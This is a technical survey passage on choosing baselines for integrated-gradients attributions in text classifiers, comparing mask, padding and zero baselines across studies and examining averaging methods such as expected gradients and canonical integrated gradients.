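The model's behaviour on blends of a mask and a real word can change the attributions even if the model handles every masked text perfectly. Let a and b describe two tokens, with 0 for a mask and 1 for the real word, and suppose the output is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Training covers all four combinations, and the functions F = ab and F = a²b agree on each of them. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each token ½ for F = ab, but gives the first token ⅔ and the second ⅓ for F = a²b. The training data doesn't favour either function, so the split depends on how the model happens to behave on blends.

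The problem disappears if each token moves while the others stay in place, as in Enguehard's method. Each token's total then depends only on the outputs for two inputs, the text with the word and the text with a mask in its place, and the model trained on both kinds of input. In the example, each token would get 1, so the totals no longer add up to the change from a fully masked text. The formula in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a single token's path without specifying whether the others move with it, so it fits either version.

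Nguyen found that in Steerling-8B, unlike in OLMoE, the gap between the attributions and the expected total shrank as the number of steps grew. But the path started from zeros rather than masks, so the result doesn't show how the model handles blends of masks and words. Convergence on a path from masks wouldn't settle that either, because integrated gradients divides the credit between a and b differently for the functions ab and a²b, even though both are smooth.

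## How much do attributions change with the baseline, and does one score best?

Most controlled comparisons of baselines use text classifiers. A classifier's output is a single number, so researchers can remove words from a text and measure how much the output changes. Bastings and colleagues compared zero, mask and padding baselines on classifiers, and Enguehard compared mask and padding in 2023. The mask did better on average in both comparisons. In 2025, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* tested those three baselines and a mean-embedding baseline on another model, and the mask came last.

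### Scoring a ranking of words

These comparisons score only the order in which the attributions rank the words, not the values themselves. Suppose a classifier gives the review "The acting was truly superb" a 0.96 probability of being positive. Sanyal and Ren remove the top-ranked 20% of words, and Enguehard copied their set-up, so in this review the test removes one word. They use three scores:

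- **Comprehensiveness:** the drop in the predicted class's probability when they delete the top-ranked words. Higher is better.
- **Sufficiency:** the drop in that probability when they keep only the top-ranked words. Lower is better.
- **Log-odds:** log(p_after / p_before), where p_after is the probability once padding has replaced the top-ranked words. Lower is better. Despite the name, the ratio is between probabilities, not odds.

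With invented probabilities, a ranking that puts "superb" first scores much better than one that puts "The" first:

| | "superb" ranked first | "The" ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the top word | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Probability with only the top word | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Probability with padding in its place | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency | 0.03 | 0.44 |
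| Log-odds | −0.47 | −0.01 |

Sanyal and Ren print the comprehensiveness formula with its two terms swapped, which would give good rankings negative scores. Their results are nearly all positive, which fits the definition above.

All three scores depend on how the model reacts to damaged text. An alternative is to measure precision on planted shortcuts. The researcher trains a model to rely on certain known tokens, then checks what share of the top-ranked tokens are the planted ones. This test removes no tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a replacement token.

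### Planted clue words

Bastings and colleagues planted made-up tokens in three ways. In the simplest, the token "#0" or "#1" anywhere in a text determined its label. In the second, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, "#0" and "#1" both appeared, and whichever came first determined the label.

They made each synthetic example by taking a real text, inserting the tokens at random positions and setting the label to match. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also put single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

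They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that each contained a shortcut, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than guessing. So it is fairly safe to treat the planted tokens as the right answer.

The datasets were SST2 (film reviews of about 20 tokens), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The LSTM had no mask token, so its unknown-word token served as the mask. The table gives the precision of integrated gradients when F is a logit.

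| Dataset and shortcut | BERT: zero | BERT: mask | BERT: padding | LSTM: zero | LSTM: unknown word | LSTM: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, one token | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, one token | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
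| IMDB, token in context | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity, one token | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

With one planted token, precision is the share of texts in which that token ranked first. For BERT on IMDB, precision was 99% with the mask baseline and 28% with padding, so switching between them changed the top-ranked token in at least 71% of the reviews. On SST2, switching from the zero baseline to padding changed it in at least 50% of the texts.

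The mask baseline was best or tied for best in eight of BERT's nine settings. Padding was best in the ninth, which used one-token shortcuts on SST2, but it did badly on the same shortcut in longer reviews. The gap between the best and worst baselines averaged 0.38 for BERT and 0.10 for the LSTM. The LSTM's gaps were negligible for single tokens but reached 0.28 on the toxicity data, where the zero baseline was clearly best for the two-token shortcuts.

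All these results come from a single run, with one trained model per setting. A different training run could easily reverse a gap as small as 0.71 against 0.79. It seems less likely to reverse one as large as 0.99 against 0.28, but the experiment can't rule that out. The planted tokens were also new to the vocabulary, so BERT learned their embeddings only in fine-tuning. These embeddings may lie at different distances from the baselines than those of ordinary words do.

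For BERT, a simpler method that needs no baseline did far better than integrated gradients with any baseline tested. It ranks tokens by the length of their gradient vectors, and it had an average precision of 0.98. However, it can't show whether a token counted for or against the prediction, and for the LSTM its precision was only about 0.5 in six of the nine settings.

### Logits or probabilities

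The mask baseline's lead over the zero baseline almost disappeared when Bastings and colleagues explained probabilities instead of logits. With 1,000 steps on BERT, average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.46 for the mask and from 0.36 to 0.27 for padding, but stayed at 0.44 for zero. On the toxicity data, the mask did worse than zero with all three shortcuts.

Attributing a probability instead of a logit changes how much each part of the path contributes. Suppose the logit rises evenly from 0 at the baseline to 8 at the input. Each quarter of the path then accounts for a quarter of the logit's rise. The probability, however, rises from 0.50 to 0.88 in the first quarter, which is about 76% of its total rise, and from 0.98 to almost 1 in the second half, which is less than 4%.

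Attributions for a probability can therefore depend mostly on inputs close to the baseline, where each token is mostly mask or padding mixed with a little of the original word. This could explain the lower precision, although Bastings and colleagues didn't test it.

### Mask against padding

Enguehard compared the two tokens on three sentiment datasets: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes (short review sentences). The comparison included ordinary integrated gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, which changes one word at a time. The table gives the comprehensiveness scores.

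| Model and dataset | Ordinary: mask | Ordinary: padding | Sequential: mask | Sequential: padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST2 | 0.345 | 0.235 | 0.392 | 0.393 |
| BERT, IMDB | 0.302 | 0.117 | 0.364 | 0.352 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.307 | 0.201 | 0.390 | 0.360 |
| DistilBERT, SST2 | 0.445 | 0.251 | 0.473 | 0.466 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.534 | 0.186 | 0.564 | 0.585 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.341 | 0.208 | 0.331 | 0.378 |
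| RoBERTa, SST2 | 0.405 | 0.227 | 0.440 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 0.441 | 0.169 | 0.404 | 0.291 |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | 0.354 | 0.151 | 0.361 | 0.318 |
| Average | 0.386 | 0.194 | 0.413 | 0.393 |

For ordinary integrated gradients, switching from padding to masks doubled the average. Masks also gave better sufficiency in all nine settings, but the difference was sometimes small. For BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, the scores were 0.410 and 0.414.

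Random variation is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Sanyal and Ren had already run ordinary integrated gradients with padding on the same models and datasets, and in eight of the nine settings their comprehensiveness was within 0.01 of Enguehard's. The exception was RoBERTa on IMDB, where they got 0.226 and Enguehard got 0.169.

The sequential method varied much less, and only RoBERTa on IMDB changed by more than 0.05. Replacing one word with a mask probably has a similar effect to replacing it with padding when the rest of the sentence is intact, but a sentence made entirely of masks can be very different from one made entirely of padding.

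The baseline also changed which method looked better. Sanyal and Ren's Discretized Integrated Gradients replaces the straight path with one that passes close to real words. In Enguehard's results, it had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary integrated gradients in all nine settings with padding, but lower comprehensiveness in all nine with masks. Using only one of these baselines would have given a clear but misleading answer about the two paths.

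The log-odds scores are harder to interpret. Gradient times input uses no explicit baseline, so its scores should be the same in the mask and padding results. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency are nearly the same, but its log-odds are not. For BERT on IMDB, comprehensiveness is 0.089 in the mask results and 0.087 in the padding results, while log-odds is −0.291 in the mask results and −0.654 in the padding results.

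Of the three scores, only log-odds needs a replacement token in Sanyal and Ren's definitions. The most likely explanation is that the replacement changed from padding to the mask along with the baseline. Enguehard doesn't mention such a change, so this is an inference from the numbers. If so, the log-odds scores for the two baselines come from different tests and aren't comparable. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency results don't have this problem.

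### When the test uses the same token as the baseline

Using the mask in both the baseline and the test can favour the mask baseline. Suppose each word's embedding is a single number and the second position counts three times as much as the first:

F = x₁ + 3x₂

Suppose the input is (4, 2), so F = 10, and the mask's embedding is 1.5. With a zero baseline, the attributions are 4 and 6, so the second word ranks higher. A mask baseline reverses the ranking, because the attributions become 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 and 3 × (2 − 1.5) = 1.5. The table shows how far F falls when a test removes each word.

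| How the test removes a word | Drop if it removes the first word | Drop if it removes the second word |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with zero | 4 | 6 |
| Replaces it with a mask | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Deletes it and closes the gap | 8 | 6 |

A test that replaces words with zeros or masks favours the baseline that uses the same replacement. This always happens for a linear model. Swapping a word for a replacement r changes the output by exactly the attribution that the word gets with r as the baseline, so the word with the largest effect also gets the largest attribution.

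Deleting words also biases the comparison, here in favour of the mask baseline's ranking, because removing the first word moves the second into a position where it has less effect.

For the sequential method, the match holds even if the model isn't linear. With a mask baseline, a word's total attribution equals the drop in F when a mask replaces that word, so the method must get the best possible score on a test that also masks one word and measures the same output. Enguehard's comprehensiveness test deletes several words in longer texts, so the match isn't exact there, but the test still closely resembles the method.

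*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for images, using deletion scores, which measure how quickly the output falls as the top-ranked pixels are replaced. For a linear model, integrated gradients and gradient times input get the best possible score when the replacement is zero. When the test adds random noise to the pixels instead, methods that use the gradient without multiplying it by the input do best.

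Picard and colleagues also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images and several kinds of pixel replacement. The ranking changed considerably with the kind of replacement. It was more stable in the reverse test, which starts from a fully replaced image and adds the top-ranked pixels back. But 80% of that test's score came from images unlike the training data, so they didn't consider it more reliable.

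Bastings and colleagues provide some evidence for text from their tests of LIME, a method that removes random sets of words from a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. On BERT, replacing the removed words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with the mask. With the token-in-context shortcut on SST2, precision was 0.88 with the unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask. Deleting the words was worse on average than replacing them.

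They suggest that this is because BERT's fine-tuning doesn't include the mask but does include the unknown-word token, which their training also used to replace random words. The unknown-word token might therefore also have been a better baseline for integrated gradients on BERT, but they tried that baseline only on the LSTM.

One proposed remedy, described in *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), is a "soft" version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that sets only a random part of each token's embedding to zero. If a token has an importance of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and its embedding has 768 numbers, the comprehensiveness test keeps each number with probability 0.2, or about 154 in total, and the sufficiency test keeps about 614.

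This keeps some information about every word and leaves the words in their original positions, which should bring the altered text closer to what the model normally receives. But the test still replaces numbers with zeros, so it may favour a zero baseline, just as a masking test favours a mask baseline.

### A later comparison with the opposite result

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* tested four baselines on about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets, using a RoBERTa model that scores how goal-directed a text is. The score can be positive or negative and is not a class probability. All four baselines kept the start and end markers, and the comparison of their comprehensiveness and sufficiency used 300 steps.

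The four baselines performed similarly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zero, padding and the mean embedding were practically equal. The mask was consistently worst for comprehensiveness on all four datasets, and for sufficiency when the test kept only a small share of the words. The difference was statistically significant, but with thousands of texts even a small difference can be. The paper describes the effect of the baseline as weak, and shows the results as curves without giving numbers.

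These scores therefore ruled out the mask but didn't distinguish between the other three baselines. The paper chose zero mainly because the model's output at that baseline was closest to zero at nearly all text lengths. Zero also had a lower numerical error than padding or the mean embedding, but a higher one than the mask. Neither result shows that zero ranks the words better, since a larger error only means that more steps are needed.

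The code in the master's thesis of the same title suggests another reason for caution. To measure sufficiency, it keeps only the tokens with the largest absolute attributions. The start marker is the same in the baseline and the input, so its attribution is zero and the code deletes it. But the model computes its score from the vector in the start marker's position. If the study ran the code as printed, the model in the sufficiency test computed its score from the vector for whichever remaining word came first.

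This makes the sufficiency scores less meaningful, but it doesn't explain why the mask did worst, because it would affect all four baselines. The comprehensiveness test keeps the markers, so it doesn't have this problem.

The sequential method, run with a zero baseline, also showed little advantage in the study. It beat ordinary integrated gradients only on comprehensiveness, and only for texts of up to about ten tokens. In Enguehard's results, the advantage also depended on the baseline. On average, the sequential method doubled comprehensiveness with a padding baseline but raised it by only 0.027 with a mask baseline. Much of its apparent advantage may therefore come from comparisons in which the ordinary method had a poor baseline.

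### Why the results disagree

The type of model can't be the whole explanation, because Enguehard found a large advantage for the mask over padding on RoBERTa, and the 2025 study found the reverse on a RoBERTa model trained for another task. The number of steps is also an unlikely cause. Enguehard used 50 steps and the 2025 study used 300, but raising the number from 50 to 250 changed the comprehensiveness of BERT's mask baseline on SST2 only from 0.345 to 0.352. Both studies also appear to have measured comprehensiveness by deleting words.

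Fine-tuning is a more plausible cause, since it can change how a model responds to a row of masks or padding. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* and the 2025 study both looked for a baseline with an output near zero, but on different models. The 2025 study chose a zero baseline. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* chose the mask over padding and didn't report results for zeros.

How the studies ranked words may also matter. Sanyal and Ren removed the words with the highest attributions, while the 2025 study removed those with the largest absolute attributions, because a word can push its score up or down. Suppose one baseline gives three words attributions of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and another gives them 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. The order from highest to lowest is the same, but by absolute value the first word ranks highest with the first baseline and the third word ranks highest with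 the second. Ranking by absolute value therefore makes the scores more sensitive to a baseline that shifts all the attributions up or down.

The tasks also differ in how many words matter. In Bastings and colleagues' texts, a single planted token determines the label, whereas a film review's sentiment depends on several words that often repeat the same opinion, and a text's goal-directedness may depend on its overall phrasing. A baseline that makes one decisive word stand out isn't necessarily the best for dividing credit among many words that each have a small effect.

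"Zero" may also mean different things in different studies. The thesis code sets the word embeddings to zero and lets the model add the positions afterwards, which avoids the problem that layer normalisation causes when the whole sum shrinks. Bastings and colleagues don't say whether the vectors they set to zero in BERT included the positions, so the study where zero did poorly and the one where it did well may not have tested the same baseline.

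No study has varied these factors one at a time on the same model, so it isn't clear which matters most. The comparisons also leave out models trained on far more masks, such as the diffusion language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. A mask baseline could plausibly score better on such a model than on a classifier fine-tuned without masks.

### The case for and against removal tests

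Most of this evidence comes from removing words, so its value depends on whether such tests are trustworthy. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* discusses this question for images, where they are usually called ablation tests.

The main argument for them is that judging explanations by eye instead can be badly misleading. The article describes a network that recognises handwritten digits in images altered so that the brightness of the top left corner gives away the digit. An edge detector highlights the digit and looks like a good explanation, but removing the corner shows that the network relies heavily on it. A sentiment classifier could rely on a punctuation mark in the same way, and readers might then prefer an explanation that wrongly highlighted "superb".

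The main argument against them is that the altered inputs are unlike anything in the training data. When the output falls, the cause could be the lost information or the unfamiliar input. The same problem applies to a review with a fifth of its words missing.

According to the article, integrated gradients also feeds the model unfamiliar inputs, because it uses blends of the baseline and the real input along the path. Anyone who rejects removal tests for this reason should therefore have similar doubts about the attributions, though this doesn't make the tests reliable. Measuring precision on planted tokens avoids the problem in the test, but not in integrated gradients itself.

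A second difficulty is that features can carry the same information, like "superb" and "brilliant" in the same review. Similarly, a pixel's value is largely predictable from its neighbours, so removing that pixel alone may have little effect on the model's output.

Retraining the model on altered data would make the altered inputs similar to the model's training data, but it can also make a correct explanation look wrong. If two features carry the same information and the model uses only one, a correct explanation will credit that one. When that feature is removed from the data, the retrained model can use the other and perform just as well.

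The article also reports removal tests on 1,000 images. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others when the test removed the top-ranked pixels. A blurred copy of the image did as well as these when the test removed pixels by blurring them. This would be expected if a baseline scores better when it matches what replaces the removed pixels, and the article raises the question of whether uniform noise would similarly benefit from a test that used noise.

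### Do equal scores mean equal explanations?

Two baselines can get the same score and still highlight different words. In the 2025 study, zero, padding and the mean embedding had almost the same comprehensiveness scores, but this doesn't show that they ranked the same words first. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and deleting either has the same effect, a ranking gets the same score whichever of the two it puts first.

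A more direct measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of all the tokens under two baselines:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tokens and dᵢ is the difference between token i's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1.

No published study seems to report this correlation between baselines for integrated gradients on text. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) reports it for image classifiers, in measuring how much a visual concept contributes to a class. Its results with a zero baseline generally correlated highly with those from a dataset-average baseline and a random baseline, across five pairs of concept and class at seven layers of each network.

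That result may not carry over to text, because its baselines replace feature maps inside the network rather than the input. In many image networks, a zero in a feature map means that the network didn't detect a certain pattern there, so zero is a fairly natural way to represent absence. An embedding of zeros has no such meaning in a language model.

The correlation can also stay high when an explanation changes in a way readers would notice. If the first- and fifth-ranked of 20 tokens swap ranks and the others keep theirs, Σdᵢ² is 4² + 4² = 32 and ρ is still 0.98, even though a different word is now ranked most important. A study of baselines for text would therefore need to report how often the top-ranked tokens change as well as the overall correlation.

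## Does averaging over several baselines solve the problem?

No single baseline scored best in every comparison, so an obvious alternative is to compute attributions from many baselines and average them. This fixes some faults of a single baseline, but the user still has to choose which baselines to average, and for text that is about as hard as choosing one.

### Expected gradients

The best-known version is expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced. The user picks a distribution D of baselines, usually the training data, and averages the attributions from all of them:

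EGᵢ(x) = E[IGᵢ(x; x′)], with x′ drawn from D

Here E stands for the average over baselines, and IGᵢ(x; x′) is the integrated-gradients attribution for number i with baseline x′.

Completeness carries over. For each baseline the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), and F(x) is the same every time, so

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = F(x) − E[F(x′)]

The attributions therefore explain the difference between this output and the average output over the baselines. No single input has to produce that average, which removes one obstacle to using the average prediction as the reference.

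For F = x₁·x₂ with the input (2, 3), the baselines (2, 0) and (0, 3) gave opposite explanations. The table also includes the average of these two explanations to show what averaging does. The last row uses the midpoint of the two baselines, (1, 1.5), as a single baseline.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
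| Average of these attributions | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

From the baseline (1, 1.5), x₁ rises by 1 while x₂ averages 2.25, and x₂ rises by 1.5 while x₁ averages 1.5, so each token gets an attribution of 2.25. Averaging the attributions is therefore different from averaging the baselines, and in this example the two methods produce attributions with different sums.

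The difference comes from how the baselines pair their values. In both, one token has its full value and the other is zero. If the user instead draws x₁ from {2, 0} and x₂ from {0, 3} independently, the baselines (2, 3), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0) are equally likely, with attributions of (0, 0), (0, 6), (6, 0) and (3, 3). Their average is (2.25, 2.25), the same as for the midpoint. So two distributions with the same values at each position can give different results. For text, this means that drawing whole sentences can give different attributions from drawing each word separately.

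For a linear model, averaging the attributions from several baselines gives the same result as using one baseline at their average. The extra computation is useful only because language models aren't linear.

### Fewer accidental zeros

With several baselines, a token automatically gets zero attribution only from those that match it. In the table, each of the two tokens gets 0 from one baseline and 6 from the other, so each averages 3.

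*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the gaps left by a single baseline as a main reason for averaging. If the baseline is one image of random noise, some of its pixels will happen to resemble the photograph's, and the explanation will leave them out. Averaging over several noise images fills in these gaps because each image resembles the photograph at different pixels.

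How often a word matches the baseline depends on how common the word is. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of ordinary English, so if the user draws tokens by frequency, about 5% of the baselines give it zero attribution. A rare word almost never matches. But if every baseline keeps the start marker, the marker still gets exactly zero, and so does "Patient" at the start of a medical note if the baselines are training notes that all begin with that word. Averaging can't show how the model uses something that all the baselines share with the input.

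Averaging also leaves the user to choose a distribution of baselines, as *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* acknowledges. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.96 probability of being positive. If the baselines are all the reviews in a balanced dataset, with an average output of 0.50, the attributions explain a difference of 0.46. If the baselines are only the positive reviews, with an average of 0.95, they explain a difference of 0.01. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first explains why the review counts as positive, and the second explains why it scores slightly higher than other positive reviews.

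A user could also average over the standard baselines, such as zeros, masks and padding, but the weights are hard to justify. In Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, integrated gradients found the planted words much more often with the mask baseline than with padding, yet an equal average would give both baselines the same weight. The article raises a similar question about which colours to average over for images, and why.

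### Where the baselines come from

For text, there are at least four places to draw them from. The examples in the table are invented.

| Source of the baseline | Possible baseline for "The film was superb" |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary, all tokens equally likely | "turbine Oslo 1867 quay" |
| Vocabulary, weighted by frequency | "of in the was" |
| Training texts | "I hated every minute" |
| Words proposed by a masked language model | "The acting was excellent" |

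Drawing all tokens with equal probability makes rare ones appear more often than they do in ordinary text, and an equal-weight average embedding overweights them in the same way. Nearly every baseline is therefore a sequence of unusual words and fragments, and the model has probably never seen anything like it.

Sampling words by frequency makes each word ordinary, but the sequence is still not a sentence. These baselines are mostly function words, so they contain few words that express an opinion about a film. However, some of the function words appear where they are ungrammatical, and "not" appears about as often as it does in ordinary English.

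Using whole training texts as baselines is closest to the usual form of expected gradients. These texts keep the relations between words, and both ends of every path are texts that the model can handle. But each baseline also has its own content, so comparing a review with "I hated every minute" measures its distance from a strong negative opinion. Only averaging over many reviews can make the reference roughly neutral.

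A masked language model predicts words that fit the context, so the baseline stays realistic and close to the input. This closeness can hide important words. In "San Francisco", a good model will nearly always predict "Francisco" after "San", and every such draw gives "Francisco" an attribution of zero, even if the classifier relies on it. In a review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant", the model is likely to replace either word with more praise, so the classifier's output barely changes.

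*Canonical Integrated Gradients* (Hentschel, 2026) describes the corresponding dispute about Shapley values. One side replaces features without regard to the others, arguing that an explanation should be true to the model, including its behavior on unlikely inputs. The other side wants replacements that fit the remaining features, so that the explanation stays true to the data. Drawing replacement words from the vocabulary follows the first approach, and using words proposed in context follows the second.

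The user must also choose how many words to replace at once. Hiding every word leaves the masked model with no context, while hiding one word at a time is close to Enguehard's sequential method, with sampled words in place of a mask. Both options may be unsuitable for names. Changing only part of "Palm Coast" is unlikely to produce another Florida city, so Captum's Llama 2 tutorial lets the user treat a whole phrase as one feature. A sampler for baselines could also replace whole phrases, but the replacement might have a different number of tokens.

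A fifth option, common for images, is to add random noise to the input and use the noisy copies as baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that expected gradients then closely resembles SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an input. If the noise added to a text's embeddings is slight, the baselines keep most of the text's information, so the attributions explain why the output differs from the output for a noisy version of the same text, not for a text with words missing.

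### Lining up two texts

Images in a dataset usually have the same size, but texts don't have the same length. Captum's code for sampled baselines requires each baseline to have the same dimensions as the input, which leaves the user with three options:

- **Cut longer texts.** This keeps ordinary words at every position, but a baseline may stop in the middle of a sentence or lose the verdict at the end of a review.
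- **Pad shorter texts.** If the input has 12 tokens and the baseline 8, the last four tokens get a comparison with padding and the others a comparison with words. The problems of the padding baseline come back for part of the text.
- **Use only texts of the same length.** This avoids both problems, but short reviews may be more positive than long ones, so the average output can change with length. There may also be few candidates for a long text.

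Even when the input and baseline have the same length, the method pairs their words by position. If the input is "The film was superb" and the baseline is "I hated every minute", it pairs "film" with "hated" and "superb" with "minute". Suppose a model adds up word scores, with 3 for "superb", −3 for "hated" and 0 for the other words. The output rises from −3 for the baseline to 3 for the input. "Superb" gets an attribution of 3, but so does "film", because it replaced "hated".

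Averaging can fix this if the second position of the baselines holds positive words as often as negative ones, because their effects on "film" then cancel out. But it takes more than a few baselines. Suppose a tenth of the baselines have a word with a value of −3 in that position, a tenth have a word with a value of 3, and the rest have a neutral word. The attribution for "film" then has a standard deviation of about 1.3 across baselines. The average is typically off from the correct value of 0 by about 0.6 with 5 baselines and about 0.13 with 100.

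Averaging doesn't fix the path between each baseline and the input. Halfway from one sentence to the other, the model receives a blend of "The" and "I", a blend of "film" and "hated", and so on. The words in each blend are unrelated, and the four blends together don't form a sentence. Every baseline in the average adds another path like this, although each path at least starts from real text.

An experiment by Sanyal and Ren gives some idea of how much the points between the baseline and the input matter. In one variant of their method, the path from padding to the input passed close to words picked at random from the whole vocabulary. For DistilBERT on IMDB, log-odds improved from −0.446 on the straight path to −0.834, almost as good as the −0.878 they got by choosing the words carefully. On Rotten Tomatoes the gain was smaller, from −0.424 to −0.474, compared with −0.501 for the best version.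 Staying near even an irrelevant word seems to help. Straight paths between random words don't necessarily stay near any word along the way, and the experiment doesn't show how blends of two words compare with blends of padding and a word.

### What several baselines cost

Averaging over k baselines with m steps on each path takes k × m gradients. Fifty baselines with 50 steps each take 2,500, compared with 50 for one baseline.

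Expected gradients has a cheaper estimate, because the average over baselines and the average along the path can share the same draws. For each baseline x′ⱼ, the user picks a single random point αⱼ between 0 and 1:

EGᵢ(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (xᵢ − x′ⱼᵢ) × ∂F(x′ⱼ + αⱼ(x − x′ⱼ))/∂xᵢ

Fifty baselines now take 50 gradients. The result is noisier than with 2,500, of course, but for a fixed number of gradients this is usually the better way to spend them. Let B be the variance of a token's attribution from one baseline to another, and W the average variance of the gradient term along a path. With random points on each path, the variance of the estimate is

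B/k + W/(k × m)

More steps reduce only the second term, while more baselines reduce both. In the two-token example, with (2, 0) and (0, 3) equally likely, the first token's attribution is 0 or 6, so B is 9. The gradient term is constant along each path, so W is 0. With 1,000 gradient evaluations, using 20 baselines with 50 steps each gives a standard error of 3/√20, or about 0.67, while using 1,000 baselines with one point each gives about 0.09. Evenly spaced points can make the second term smaller than the formula implies, but they don't change B/k.

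Drawing one point per baseline also leaves the user without a usable attribution for any individual baseline, so they can't see whether the baselines agree. It makes the completeness check less informative too, because the attributions from a single random point rarely add up to the whole change in output for its baseline. Only the average over many draws should match the average change in output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that expected gradients approached its expected total more slowly than integrated gradients did with the same number of samples.

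*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* objects that several remedies for unstable attributions, including averaging over noisy copies, need many more passes through the network. It instead searches for one better baseline per input by making the network locally unlearn that input, a method it tests on images. The computation then goes into searching rather than averaging, and the attributions again depend on a single baseline.

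### Averaging only over neutral predictions

Hentschel proposes a rule for choosing the distribution. Hentschel thinks the question to answer is why the model made this prediction rather than the one it would make with no information about the case. This neutral prediction, f₀, is the average outcome for a model that predicts a quantity and the set of class frequencies for a classifier.

Many inputs usually produce the neutral prediction, which was the main difficulty with Tan's maximum entropy baseline. Hentschel uses this as an advantage. Canonical Integrated Gradients averages over all the realistic inputs that the model scores as neutral:

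CIG(x) = E[IG(x; x′)], over data x′ with f(x′) = f₀

Since few real examples hit f₀ exactly, the method gives each training example a weight that falls as its prediction moves away from f₀:

qⱼ ∝ exp(−½ × ((f(x′ⱼ) − f₀)/τ)²)

The width τ controls how strict the selection is. Hentschel sets it to a low percentile of the prediction gaps, such as the fifth. A final step changes the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀. The attributions then add up to f(x) − f₀.

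One of Hentschel's examples uses the function f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with both features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction at the average input, (0, 0), is 1. Attributions computed from a mean baseline therefore sum to f(x) − 1 instead of f(x) − 2. Expected gradients and the new method both give attributions that sum to f(x) − 2, but for every input the new method gives the first feature 0.44 more and the second 0.44 less. The new method also needs fewer baselines, because its variance between baselines is 1.83, compared with 7 for expected gradients.

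The other two examples use real data: small images of handwritten digits and tabular records of house sales. None of the examples uses text. The table compares the new method with expected gradients.

| Agreement between the two methods | Digits | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of overall feature importance | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| Median similarity of the attributions for one prediction | 0.95 | 0.99 |
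| Predictions with the same top feature | about 55% | about 80% |

Similarity here is the cosine, which is 1 when the attributions are proportional. The two methods give nearly the same answer about which pixels matter across the whole dataset, but they give different answers about the most important pixel in a single image almost half the time. Explanations of text are usually about a single input too.

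The method was also faster on the house prices, taking 1.5 seconds for 1,000 predictions, compared with 18.7 seconds for expected gradients. Most of the speedup probably comes from using 123 baselines instead of 1,000. Hentschel measured the variance between baselines on the digits and found it only about 8% higher for expected gradients, so a smaller random sample would have saved time there too.

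This looks feasible for text. The user runs the model on a set of training texts, which needs no gradients, and keeps those with predictions near f₀. For a sentiment classifier, these would include bland reviews and mixed ones such as "The acting was superb and the plot was awful". The distortions that make one mixed review a poor baseline should partly cancel in an average over many, but the problems of length and position remain.

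A confident classifier causes another problem. Suppose Liu and Avci's toxicity classifier gives every toxic comment a logit difference of 5 and every other comment −5. The neutral prediction of 0.097, the share of comments that are toxic, corresponds to a difference of −2.23, and no comment is near it. Hentschel attributes logits, so the weights must bring the average difference to −2.23. This requires giving toxic comments 28% of the weight, nearly three times their share of the data. Plain expected gradients would have an average difference of −4.03, which isn't neutral on this scale. Weighting makes the average neutral, but each attribution in that average still uses a baseline comment that isn't neutral.

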